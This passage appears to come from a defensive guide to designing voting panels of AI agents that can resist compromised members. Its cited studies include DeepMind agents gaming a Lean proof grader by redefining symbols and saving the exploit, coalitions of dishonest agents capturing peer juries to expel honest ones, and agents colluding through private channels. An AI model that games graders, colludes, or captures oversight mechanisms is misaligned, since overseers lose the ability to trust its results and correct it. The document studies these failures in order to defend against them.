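One member's choices can weaken everyone else. In another of Florian and colleagues' examples, a single failure can stop a network of seven validators. Five of them seem able to withstand two failures, since each needs agreement from any five of the seven. But validator 0 needs validators 1 and 2 as well as itself, and validator 1 needs three of validators 0 to 3, including itself. If validator 2 fails, validator 0 cannot proceed, and then neither can validator 1. That leaves four working validators, one fewer than the rest need. Splitting the same network would take three validators, so a check for splits alone would miss the problem.

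Checking for overlap can also be slow. *Complexity of the quorum intersection property of the Federated Byzantine Agreement System* (Lachowski, 2019) proves that deciding whether a network contains two quorums with no common member is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Real networks are often manageable, because only validators that belong to a minimal quorum (one that contains no smaller quorum) affect the answer. *python-fbas*, a free tool, uses general-purpose constraint solvers to find the smallest blocking and splitting sets in live Stellar data. It can also group validators by organisation or country, which matters if one break-in or court order could affect several at once.

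Measurements of Stellar show how much these sets can change:

- In January 2019, two validators could halt the whole network by failing, and the Stellar Development Foundation ran both, as Kim, Kwon and Kim (2019) found in *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?* There were 44 active validators at the time.
- On 15 May 2019, the network stopped for 67 minutes because several organisations took their validators down for maintenance at once, according to Rice, in *Decentralization, double time*, an article published by the foundation.
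- In late September 2019, one validator and then a second adopted settings that let each form a quorum alone. This technically broke the overlap, but Florian and colleagues think it was a mistake, and no other validator relied on either of them.
- In November 2020, a single cloud hosting company could have blocked the network, because it hosted so many of the important validators.
- In 2025, the network depended on seven organisations and a threshold of five, so any three could halt it. Rice gave a target of thirteen organisations by the end of that year, enough to withstand four failures.
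- In August 2026, three more organisations were due to join the core group, according to Fernández da Ponte, in *The company you keep*.

None of these events was an attack, and the one that stopped the network was a block rather than a split. With seven organisations and a threshold of five, three equivocators could also have caused a split, but they would have acted under their own names because the important operators identify themselves publicly.

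Letting members choose whom to trust protects a network from fake voters, because a new validator has no influence until others add it to their lists. But it also makes the core group hard to change. Florian and colleagues prove that outsiders can't alter its membership unless existing members cooperate or the outsiders accept the risk of a split.

### Votes written as sentences

All of this detection requires a program that can tell whether two votes conflict. That is easy when each vote contains a fingerprint and a choice to approve or reject, but language models often answer in sentences. "Deploy once the login test passes" and "Release it if login works" may mean the same thing, but a program that counts exact matches would treat them as different. An agent that worded its decision differently for two other agents might even look like an equivocator.

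A split is harder to notice when agents sign the same statement but interpret it differently. All ten agents could sign "deploy after the test passes" while five have a two-minute test in mind and five a full security test. The group would have one valid certificate and no contradictory signatures, but its members could still act differently.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a group could certify that its members agree in meaning. Each agent submits a verdict with its reasons, and the messaging system ensures that all honest agents receive the same text from each sender. Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings should get similar lists. If enough answers share a verdict and their lists are similar enough, the agents sign a rounded average of those lists. If only the verdicts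 agree, they sign the verdict alone, and otherwise they record that they reached no decision.

The check on meaning did not let the group safely settle any more questions than an ordinary count of verdicts. Xu and colleagues prove that whenever enough similar answers exist to guarantee a valid verdict, the ordinary count already has a large enough margin. In their tests, both methods settled the same tasks, which made up 72% of the total when attackers wrote their answers in advance and 64% when attackers could read the honest answers first.

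Xu and colleagues also found a way for attackers to capture their protocol. Eight honest agents split five to three in favour of the verdict "insufficient", and two attackers voted "support", which tied the vote at five each. The published tie-break rule favoured "support". The three honest supporters and two attackers had worded their responses similarly enough to count as agreeing, and the protocol needed only five signatures, so it certified the honest minority's verdict. Xu and colleagues fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote, and the share of tasks settled fell by no more than two percentage points. Requiring seven signatures would also have stopped the attack, but the honest majority of five couldn't have reached that threshold either.

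The check on meaning was also poor at catching attackers who voted for the same verdict as honest agents but gave corrupted reasons. With the filter set to wrongly reject 5% of honest answers, the trained language software caught at most 8% of these attacks. A simple word comparison, which needed no training, caught 38% to 80%. Honest agents phrased their reasons so differently that many attacks fell within the normal range. When Xu and colleagues made the agents use a stricter format, honest answers became twenty times less varied. The attacks stayed as far from them as before, so they stood out.

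For the software panel, this favours having each agent sign its choice from a fixed list, along with both the fingerprint of the exact release and the identifiers of the evidence it used. Any condition, such as which test must pass, should have its own field. The agents can still explain themselves in free text, but the gate shouldn't have to interpret it.

A signed summary of meaning may still help an auditor who isn't allowed to see the original answers. The rounded average that Xu and colleagues used ranked a faithful account of the agents' reasoning above a substituted one about 74% of the time. An ordinary fingerprint did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The rounded average might be enough to decide which records to examine more closely, but it is far weaker evidence than two contradictory signatures.

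## Recovering from a false quorum

A split quorum can be detected from contradictory signatures, but a false quorum usually doesn't produce any. In the flawed release, four honest agents missed the flaw, three compromised agents added their approvals, and all seven signed only once. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) defines a proof of guilt as a set of messages that could not exist if the accused had followed the protocol. Approving a bad release can't be proof of guilt under that definition, because an honest agent that misread the code would have signed the same message.

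The company therefore has to discover the error from the release itself, for example through a failed test, a server that behaves oddly or an engineer who rereads the code. It then has to stop the release, undo the damage, find the responsible agents, remove them and hold the vote again. Each step gives someone a new power that an attacker may be able to use.

### Noticing and freezing

Noticing a bad decision helps little if the agents can't stop it. Google DeepMind saw this in a study of 100 agents, built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step. They faced a problem similar to a false quorum because the system had accepted bad work and treated it as settled, although an automatic grader accepted the proofs without a vote.

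According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems in about an hour when one of them found a flaw in the grader. An agent could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and the grader would accept the proof. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved.

Fourteen agents cheated, while 24 refused and raised the alarm. One of the 24 confirmed the flaw in a test file and posted a public warning. Others demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Their complaints went to a channel that nobody monitored during the run. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* (2026) that the agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the shared library or punish whoever had submitted it.

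A vote might not have helped either, because the remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating. If removing a proof had required a majority of all 100 agents, the whistleblowers would have needed at least 27 others to look at the evidence and agree.

The ten-agent panel has a similar problem with freezes. Any four agents can already block a release by withholding their approval, so letting any four freeze one after the vote gives an attacker little extra power. But only three agents rejected the flawed release, so to freeze it they would have to persuade one of the four honest agents that approved it. If three were enough to order a freeze, the three compromised agents could stop every release, including an urgent security fix.

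One middle option is to let each agent, acting alone, freeze a release once for 30 minutes, and to require four agents or an engineer to extend the freeze. Three compromised agents taking turns could then delay a good release by 90 minutes, but that may be acceptable because the rule also gives one alert agent time to show the others what it has found.

### Challenge windows

A freeze comes too late if the gate acts as soon as the seventh approval arrives. A challenge window is a fixed wait between approval and action, during which others can present evidence against the decision. The wait should be longer for actions that are harder to undo. Changing the wording of a web page may need no wait, while deleting backups could wait for days.

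The window helps only if someone is checking. The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, so a one-day delay on withdrawals would probably not have stopped it. An attacker can also choose when the window opens, for instance by getting a release approved just before a public holiday.

If every challenge extends the wait, an attacker can delay a security fix by filing one challenge after another. The company could require a deposit from challengers and keep it if the challenge fails. This makes nuisance challenges expensive, but it also discourages honest reviewers who suspect a flaw and can't yet prove it.

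Urgent changes need an exemption from the wait, and an attacker will try to use it by describing the flawed release as urgent. The company could limit the exemption to changes it can reverse, and install them on a few servers first.

### Undoing the decision

Reinstalling the previous version of the software is often easy, but an attacker may want the company to do that. If the new version closes a security hole, the attacker could use faked evidence against it to persuade the company to bring the hole back. Automatic rollbacks should therefore be limited to versions with no known vulnerabilities.

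Reversing the decision may also leave its effects in place. In the DeepMind study, the platform automatically added accepted proofs to the library. The Next Web reports that agents browsing the library worked out how the fraudulent proofs worked and wrote the method into their reference files. The agent that discovered the exploit had also saved it in its memory for future runs. Removing the fraudulent proofs would not have removed those notes. After a bad release, the company would also need to check what its agents had stored and which later changes relied on the release.

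Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can restore backups if the only copies are gone, or make a leaked customer list secret again. When the loss is money, the group may be able to compensate the victims. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2020) proposes a blockchain that can survive a dishonest majority and that handles contradictory decisions by merging them. In its example, Alice has $1 million and hacks one of the participants so that she can pay the same million to both Bob and Carol. The system refunds wrongly decided payments and takes money from the account of the participant that cheated.

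Seizing deposits in this way has limits even for payments. The Ronin thieves took more than half a billion dollars using five validators' signatures, so each of the five would have needed a deposit of more than $100 million to cover the loss. Four of them belonged to Sky Mavis, so most of the money would have come from the company the thieves had broken into. A deposit deters a key's owner from cheating, but it doesn't deter someone who steals the key, because the deposit belongs to the owner.

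After a false quorum, the company would also have to decide, without proof of guilt, whose deposits to take. If it took the deposits of all seven agents that approved the flawed release, the operators of the four honest agents would lose money too. Those operators would then have a reason to make their agents reject anything doubtful, which would make good releases easier to block.

### Finding the responsible voters

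Suppose the company knows that exactly three of the seven approvals came from compromised agents, but not which three. If it removes three of the seven agents at random, it has a 1 in 35 chance of removing the right three. On average, it would remove 1.3 compromised agents and 1.7 honest ones.

More bad releases would narrow the search. Suppose the three compromised agents approve every one, and each time a different random four of the seven honest agents approve it by mistake. After three such releases, an average of 1.3 honest agents would have approved all of them, and after five, 0.4. But an attacker who needs only one bad release won't provide this evidence. Honest agents also share blind spots, so the same four might be fooled every time and end up with the same voting record as the compromised agents.

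An attacker could also use the investigation to frame honest agents. Suppose the attacker finds a flaw that all seven honest agents will miss, has the three compromised agents vote against the release, and reveals the flaw after the release. If the company then removes every agent that approved it, only the three compromised agents remain.

The voting record itself may be misleading. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines a system in which AI models try to prove mathematical results and a panel of three other models checks the proofs. In one case, the Gemini and GPT checkers found real errors in a proof and rejected it. The Claude checker returned only a technical error, which the system also stored as a rejection, so the vote looked unanimous. Treating a technical error as a rejection is a cautious way to run a vote, but if a company later used such records to judge its agents, an agent that had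 crashed would seem to have spotted the flaw. The record should list technical errors separately from rejections.

The company can look for signs of compromise outside the votes, such as logins to an agent's account, changes to its prompt, or a key used from an unfamiliar machine. It can also run a clean copy of each agent on the original evidence many times and record how it votes. If the clean copy rejects the release 99 times in 100, the real agent's approval is suspicious, though it could have been a rare mistake by an uncompromised agent. This test requires the original evidence exactly as the agent saw it, including any text that an attacker planted there.

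A company that owns all its agents may not need to identify the compromised ones, because it can replace all ten keys and restart every agent from a trusted version. That would be far harder to do with a human committee. But it won't fix an attack that came through something the agents share, like the tampered web application at Bybit.

### Removing them

Penalties short of removal may have little effect on an agent instructed to cause harm. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one experiment and continued offending. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict in its reasoning. In another experiment, an operator was responsible for the cheating. Removing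 an agent then achieves little if its operator can register another.

The usual threshold makes it difficult to remove compromised agents. If expelling an agent takes seven votes and three of the ten agents are compromised, all seven honest agents have to agree, so one hesitant agent can block the expulsion. If expulsion takes only four votes, the three compromised agents need to mislead just one honest agent to expel another honest one.

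Honest agents may well hesitate to remove members. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had AI agents govern a simulated fishery by writing laws as computer code, testing them and voting on them. When the fishery couldn't feed everyone, the agents readily drafted laws that removed members but often voted those laws down. The same exile law passed 8% of the time when a preview immediately identified the member it would remove, and 55% of the time when the law deferred the removal until a future crisis.

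Those agents were deciding whom to sacrifice in a shortage, and they might be less reluctant to expel a saboteur. Even so, the company should settle its removal rule and the wording of removal motions before any agent is accused. Rehm found that a single sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents removed themselves from 2.5% to 91%, so an attacker who drafts the motion may not need many votes.

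Giving the decision to an overseer avoids these votes but creates a new target. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) cites experiments by Kaushik and colleagues in which overseeing agents failed to flag collusion in public channels. It also cites work by Seyedin and colleagues in which leaders who had an incentive to keep their positions, such as a wage, used private channels to make deals with other agents during elections. An overseer who can expel voters should therefore not depend on those voters to stay in office.

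### Recovery with proof of guilt

After a split quorum, contradictory signatures can prove which members are guilty, and a group can recover even if most of its members are compromised. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden designed a recovery procedure that works with any voting protocol that produces such proofs. When a member sees two conflicting decisions, it stops work and sends the others a signed copy of its record. A leader then proposes which members to expel, with proof against each, and which record the group should restart from. The members facing expulsion can't vote on the proposal, which passes if more than half of the rest approve it.

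Suppose an attacker controls six of the ten agents. With a threshold of seven, a split exposes at least four of them. Excluding those four leaves two compromised agents and four honest ones, and four votes out of six are enough to approve the recovery. The two remaining compromised agents may be able to cause a second split, depending on the new threshold, but this would expose them too.

An attacker that controls less than one-third of the group can't cause any splits. With less than five-ninths, it can cause at most one, and with less than two-thirds, at most two. In a group of ten, that means no splits with up to three compromised agents, at most one with four or five, and at most two with six. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no protocol can do better if it must also keep making decisions when just under a third of its members are compromised and delays are unpredictable.

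Recovery has to cancel at least one of the conflicting decisions. To limit how far back the cancellations go, the procedure treats some decisions as strongly final, meaning that no recovery will reverse them. A decision becomes strongly final after standing for twice the longest time a message could take during an attack. If a message could take five minutes, the wait is ten minutes, which allows up to five for the certificate to reach everyone else and up to five for news of a conflict to come back.

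This guarantee depends on the five-minute limit. If the attacker can keep two halves of the group apart for longer, each half may treat its own decision as strongly final. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that with no limit on delays, no protocol that allows for this many attackers can restrict cancellations to recent decisions.

Recovery can also be slow. Each leader's turn lasts eight times the assumed message delay, or 40 minutes here. Five compromised leaders in a row could delay recovery by more than three hours, although the procedure picks the order at random to make this unlikely.

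The two ZLB papers also use proofs of fraud to expel members that cheat. *ZLB* assumes that compromised members would usually rather cheat than stop responding, because blockchain operators earn money by keeping their machines running. A saboteur who wants to halt a company's releases has no such reason to stay online. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* replaces the expelled members, which requires enough honest candidates, at least seven for a group of ten. If the attacker can fill the waiting list with its own agents, each expulsion may just bring in another of them.

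The flawed release would not trigger any of these procedures, because they start only when two decisions conflict. The company would have to start the recovery itself.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden designed their procedure to work without an outside administrator because the members of a blockchain may not accept anyone's authority to expel participants or cancel payments. A company has that authority over its agents, and its engineers can switch one off without the panel's approval. They should keep that power out of the agents' reach, since anyone who steals it can replace the whole panel.

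### When the attacker controls removal

If expelling an agent from a panel of ten takes seven votes, four compromised agents can block their own expulsion. Seven compromised agents can expel the three honest ones, and the certificate for the expulsion will be valid. The honest agents can't escape by raising the threshold, adding voters or changing the removal rule, because each of these changes also needs votes that the attacker controls. A rule that let any three agents expel the others would help them, but it would also let three compromised agents take over an otherwise honest panel.

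After a split, proof of guilt breaks this deadlock because it lets the group ignore the culprits' votes, however many there are. After a false quorum, each side can only accuse the other without such proof. If an accusation were enough to take away an agent's vote, the attacker would accuse the honest agents first. Someone outside the group therefore has to examine the release and decide who is right.

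A second Google DeepMind study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, gave agents powers that the earlier whistleblowers had lacked. Agents could get fraudulent proofs retracted, and juries could expel the agents responsible. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the study again had 100 agents work on 71 conjectures in Lean, in more than 200 simulations across 37 conditions. Most agents used versions of Gemini 4.

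With these powers in place, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agents, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. Without the powers, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. This is similar to the earlier study, where the 34 problems that were marked as solved after the exploit was discovered made up 48% of the total. The two studies used different models, so the comparison within the second study is better evidence that the powers made the difference.

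The system failed when dishonest agents worked together and made up about half of the group. They could then take over peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. Each expulsion would increase the dishonest agents' share of the group and make the next jury easier to capture. For example, if 50 dishonest agents out of 100 expelled 20 honest ones, they would make up 62.5% of those left.

EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better than ordinary peer juries. This makes sense because dominating a group gives a coalition less control over a jury drawn from outside it. The coalition would still gain a great deal by compromising whoever appoints the jurors.

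Fraud in a Lean proof is probably easier to establish than a flaw in a software release. Once someone points out that a proof has redefined its symbols, other agents can check for themselves. A jury for the flawed release might have to decide whether an odd piece of code is dangerous, and could make the same mistake as the four honest agents that approved it. The perfect record in the DeepMind simulations is therefore closer to a best case, and the company should expect worse.

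### Voting again

After removing agents, the company has to reset the threshold. If it correctly removes the three compromised agents and still requires seven approvals, any one of the seven left can block a release. Lowering the threshold to five would let the smaller panel withstand two new compromised voters. But if the company has removed three honest agents by mistake, the three compromised ones remain on a panel of seven. With a threshold of five, they can block any release, or pass a bad one that two honest agents approve in error. Adding new agents to restore the panel to ten is safer if the attacker can't choose them.

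The new vote also needs better evidence than the old one. Four honest agents approved the release because they missed the flaw, and they may miss it again if they see the same files. The company should also show them whatever exposed the problem, such as the failed test.

Repeated votes can help an attacker. If three compromised agents back a doubtful release and each honest agent has an even chance of approving it, the release passes half the time. If the attacker can demand a new vote after each failure, its chance of passing within three votes rises to 88%, assuming that the honest agents decide afresh each time. The company should therefore allow another vote only when the release or the evidence has changed, and someone other than the proposer should judge whether the change is real.

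## Choosing the threshold and the voters

A company that rebuilds its panel after a bad release has to choose the threshold and the voters again. A higher threshold makes decisions harder to fake but easier to block, so the best choice depends on how often each failure would happen and how much harm it would do.

Suppose two of the ten agents are compromised, and they approve every bad change and stay silent on every good one. Each of the eight honest agents approves 90% of good changes and 20% of bad ones, and their errors are independent. One proposal in ten is bad. Blocking a good change costs $1,000 in delays. Passing a bad change costs $5,000 if the company can reverse it, and $1 million if it can't, as when the change deletes the only backups. The expected cost per proposal is:

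0.9 × (chance of blocking a good change) × $1,000 + 0.1 × (chance of passing a bad change) × (cost of a bad change)

| Approvals needed | Good changes blocked | Bad changes passed | Expected cost, reversible | Expected cost, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 20% | $106 | $20,313 |
| 6 | 3.8% | 5.6% | $62 | $5,662 |
| 7 | 19% | 1.0% | $173 | $1,209 |
| 8 | 57% | 0.12% | $513 | $636 |
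| 9 | 100% | 0.01% | $900 | $908 |

The best threshold is six votes for reversible changes and eight for irreversible ones. But requiring eight votes blocks more than half of the good irreversible changes, and it saves only $264 per proposal compared with refusing all irreversible changes, which would cost $900 per proposal. If a bad change cost $10 million, refusing them all would be cheaper than using any threshold. The company would probably do better to make the change reversible, for example by keeping deleted backups in an archive for a month.

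The expected cost of irreversible changes is also very sensitive to shared mistakes. If 1% of bad changes fool every honest agent, the lowest expected cost for reversible changes rises only from $62 to $67. For irreversible changes, the cost at a threshold of eight rises from $636 to $1,634, and no threshold is cheaper than refusing everything.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, did a similar calculation with real votes. They had 28 language models judge claims, mathematical solutions, short programs and answers to questions, which produced 174,384 votes. They used half of the items to choose a threshold for each panel and the other half to test it. Choosing thresholds according to the harm of each kind of error, on the assumption that errors were independent, reduced the average loss by 13% compared with a simple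 majority. Allowing for shared errors removed about another 3% of the original loss, although it changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases. A company that can't measure shared errors can therefore still gain a lot by estimating how harmful each kind of error would be. However, the panels had no attackers, and the study weighted bad approvals at most four times as heavily as blocked good proposals, compared with 111 times in the irreversible example.

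Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be a bad sign if models err together more often on bad proposals than on good ones. Suppose ten honest agents have the error rates above, and 1% of bad changes fool all of them. Nine approvals out of ten are then about 95,000 times as likely for a good change as for a bad one, but ten out of ten are only 35 times as likely. The difference is this large because the example assumes that a shared blind spot always fools all ten agents, never just nine. A company could look more closely at unanimous approvals of risky changes, but an attacker who knew this could have one compromised agent vote no.

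### What voting theory proves

In 1952, Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions, which are listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. The rule must work for every combination of votes, treat all voters alike and treat both options alike. Finally, a voter's switch to an option must never make that option lose, and must break a tie in its favour.

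Requiring seven approvals out of ten breaks the condition that both options be treated alike, because four rejections defeat six approvals. According to the encyclopedia, this can be justified when one side has a presumption in its favour, as a defendant does in a criminal trial. A company has good reason to presume that it should keep its backups. May's theorem holds even when voters are hostile or correlated, because it doesn't depend on why they vote as they do. For the same reason, it doesn't show that the majority is likely to be right. Treating all voters alike also gives a vote cast with a stolen key the same weight as an honest agent's vote.

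*Designing Stable Elections* (Heilman, 2020) presents a result that does allow for an attacker, who can change a fixed number of votes after an odd number of agents have voted. Among all rules that approve equally many of the possible combinations of votes, counting approvals against a threshold leaves the fewest combinations in which the attacker can change the result. For example, if nine agents decide by simple majority, one changed vote could reverse the result in 49% of combinations. If they instead form three teams of three, with a majority deciding each team's vote and a majority of teams deciding the result, the figure is 70%. However, the proof weights all combinations equally, while real reviewers produce some far more often than others.

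Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same chance of being right, above one half. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If nine independent agents are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 98% of the time.

The theorem's conclusion can still hold with some hostile voters if there are enough honest ones. If three of the nine agents always vote for the wrong answer, at least five of the six honest agents must be right for the majority to be right. This happens 66% of the time, so the panel does worse than a single honest agent, which is right 80% of the time. But if 300 of 900 agents are hostile, the majority is right 99.9% of the time, because the honest agents cast an average of 480 correct votes and a majority needs only 451. In a very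 large group whose honest members are right with probability p, the majority is almost always right as long as the hostile share is below 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.8, that limit is 37.5%.

Shared errors are harder to overcome by adding voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even secret ballots don't make votes independent. Votes may be independent if we consider only cases with the same shared evidence. But when that evidence is misleading, as with the corrupted inventory, each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other main assumption.

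Li and Hai estimated how much this limits large panels. For models from different families, they found an average correlation of about 0.6, measured on an underlying scale that gives higher figures than correlating the votes directly. In their statistical model, an infinitely large panel of agents with this correlation, each right 80% of the time, is still wrong 14% of the time.

A majority vote may be no more accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best one answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select its answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. A company that cared only about accuracy might therefore use its best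 model alone. But an attacker would then need to compromise only one agent, and that is a stronger reason than accuracy to keep a panel.

### Giving better voters more weight

If good and bad changes are equally common, an approval from an agent that is right with probability p multiplies the odds that a change is good by p/(1 − p), and a rejection divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the company can give each agent a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) and follow the side with the greater total weight. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule is right more often than this one if errors are independent and the company knows each agent's reliability, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. With natural logarithms, an agent that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right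 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better agent can outvote five of the weaker ones.

The company has to estimate these reliabilities from tests, and small tests can give absurd weights. An agent that answers every test question correctly has an estimated reliability of 1, which gives it an infinite weight and lets it decide every vote alone. Berend and Kontorovich show that for ten agents that are each right 90% of the time, about 6,000 questions per agent are enough to be 95% sure that every weight is within 0.5 of its true value. Their bound is cautious, so fewer would probably do. For small samples, they analyse a simpler weight, the estimated reliability minus one half, which can never exceed 0.5.

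Hostile voters can undermine the Nitzan–Paroush rule the same way they undermine trust scores, by being reliable until a vote that matters to them. The system in *MiniRep* (2026) therefore also judges the quality of each new answer and limits the combined influence of agents that look like clones. This helps only if the system can recognise a bad answer when it matters.

Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of weighting. Kohli found that weighting nine judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that estimated reliability from the judges' agreement alone lowered the score to 70.7%. With so little to gain, a company that expects attacks could reasonably keep the votes equal, or cap each agent's weight at two votes.

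### Drawing a jury at random

Instead of asking the same ten agents every time, the company could draw a jury from a larger pool. If M of the N agents in the pool are compromised, the chance that a jury of j has exactly x compromised members is:

C(M, x) × C(N − M, j − x) / C(N, j)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b agents from a. To find the chance that an attacker controls a majority of a nine-member jury, the company adds up the results for x = 5 to x = 9. If the jury needs seven approvals, seven compromised members can pass anything and three can block anything. For a pool of 100 agents, the chances are:

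| Compromised agents in the pool | Attacker controls a majority (5 of 9) | Attacker can pass anything if 7 approvals are needed | Attacker can block anything if 7 approvals are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.00003% | 4.4% |
| 30 | 8.9% | 0.28% | 54% |
| 50 | 50% | 8.0% | 92% |

A larger jury helps if most of the pool is honest. With 30 compromised agents, the chance that the attacker controls a majority falls from 8.9% for a jury of nine to 0.7% for a jury of 25. With 50 compromised agents, the chance is 50% for every odd-sized jury. The peer juries in Google DeepMind's simulations also became vulnerable when dishonest agents made up about half of the group.

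These figures assume that the attacker can't influence the draw. Suppose the company uses a release's fingerprint to choose the jury, and the attacker proposes the release. Adding a blank line to the code changes the fingerprint and therefore the jury, so the attacker can try different versions privately and submit the one that produces the most favorable jury. With only 10 compromised agents in the pool, about 2,000 attempts give the attacker an even chance of finding a jury it controls, and a computer could make them almost instantly. To prevent this, the company should finalize the proposal before drawing the jury with a random number that the attacker can't predict or change. It should also refuse repeat draws, because with 30 compromised agents, ten draws would give the attacker a 60% chance of controlling at least one jury.

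If the company announces the jurors before they vote, an attacker can target them directly and doesn't need to compromise much of the pool. It needs five of the nine jurors to control a majority vote, or three to block a release that requires seven approvals. Notifying jurors privately and revealing their names only with their votes makes this harder, as does a short voting period. A random draw offers little protection against instructions hidden in the release, because every jury has to read it.

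### Scores and confidence instead of votes

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system called DecentLLMs that chooses the best of several answers by scoring them. Worker agents write answers separately. Each evaluator agent then gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system treats each set of five scores as a point in five-dimensional space and finds the geometric median of the evaluators' points for each answer, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Extreme scores shift this point less than they would shift an average. The answer whose median has the highest total score wins.

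On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs scored 71, compared with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a majority quorum. In both quorum systems, a leader proposes an answer. Jo didn't run the votes, but assumed that every agent with a worse answer would vote for the leader's. The 64 and 50 are the accuracy of the lowest-ranked answers that could have passed, which with nine workers are the fourth-best for the two-thirds quorum and the fifth-best for the majority quorum. The comparison therefore shows that the evaluators' top choice was right more often than their middling ones, not that scoring beats an ordinary vote for the most common answer. Most of the evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers.

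Jo then tested the scoring on one question by adding hostile evaluators to eight honest ones. The hostile evaluators gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six hostile evaluators and failed with seven. A plain average of the same scores would have withstood five, so the geometric median protected against only one more attacker in this example.

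This method would change little for a panel that approves software. If an odd number of agents each give a release a single safety score, the median passes a cut-off exactly when a majority of the scores do, so the method gives the same result as a majority vote. When agents choose between several proposals, the best one may still be unsafe, so the company would need a minimum score as well as a ranking.

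CP-WBFT gives more influence to confident agents. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, built two versions. In one, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 1, and in the other, a classifier trained on right and wrong answers estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

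Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, six of them supposedly Byzantine. The version that read internal activity chose the right answer every time, on both mathematics and safety questions, in all seven network arrangements. The version that relied on stated confidence was right 90% to 100% of the time on mathematics but only 20% to 40% on safety.

These results provide little evidence about attackers, because the "Byzantine" agents were just weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, selected because the stronger models usually got them right and the weaker ones often didn't. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that the method relies on hostile agents to report their confidence honestly. One hostile agent claiming a confidence of 1 would beat six honest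 agents averaging 0.95. Reading the models' internal activity avoids this problem only if the company runs every model itself, and even then, CP-WBFT barely helped against the trained insider described earlier.

Anand and Pappas tested a filter that discards the highest and lowest proposals and doesn't depend on any agent's confidence. In their experiment, agents saw only the previous round's proposals, and some attackers pushed high while others pushed low. If the filter removes as many proposals from each end as there are attackers, any attacker's proposal that remains must lie between two honest ones, so it can't move the group outside the range of honest proposals.

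At the most random setting tested, agents without the filter never agreed in ten runs with two attackers or in ten with four. With the filter, they agreed in all ten runs with two attackers and in nine of ten with four. Giving unfiltered groups more time did not help. With six attackers, they failed in every run, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter also helped when there were no attackers, raising agreement from six runs in ten to all ten when it was set to remove six proposals from each end. It made little difference in a second network, where agents heard from only some of the others, because those groups usually agreed without it.

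The company could adapt this filter by having each of its ten agents estimate a release's risk from 0 to 100, then discarding the three highest and three lowest estimates. Three attackers could not push the result outside the range of the honest estimates. But if only one honest agent had found a serious flaw, its high estimate would be discarded. The only aim of Anand and Pappas's game was to agree on a number, but in a release review, an agent that disagrees with all the others may be the only one that is right.

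### Choosing voters and collecting their votes

Asking the same model repeatedly adds very little protection against mistakes. When Li and Hai took three votes from one model, its errors were nearly identical, and a majority of the three hardly reduced the loss. Different models' errors were less similar. But after accounting for the task and the models' ability, Li and Hai found no clear link between sharing a family and making the same mistakes on bad proposals. This is another reason to test models together instead of counting families.

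If a panel has many models from one family, the company could give each family one vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026) argues that this helps when families differ in size and models in the same family make similar errors, as long as each family is usually right. But voting by family also makes small families attractive targets. Suppose six of ten agents are from one family and the other four are each from a different one. If approval takes four of the five family votes, an attacker can block every proposal by compromising just two of the single agents. Adding suppliers also gives attackers more companies to break into.

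Voting before any discussion protects a panel from persuasive insiders and may reduce accuracy only slightly. In *SLMJury*, no debating panel did better than its strongest member. Agents that hold different facts would still need to share their evidence before voting.

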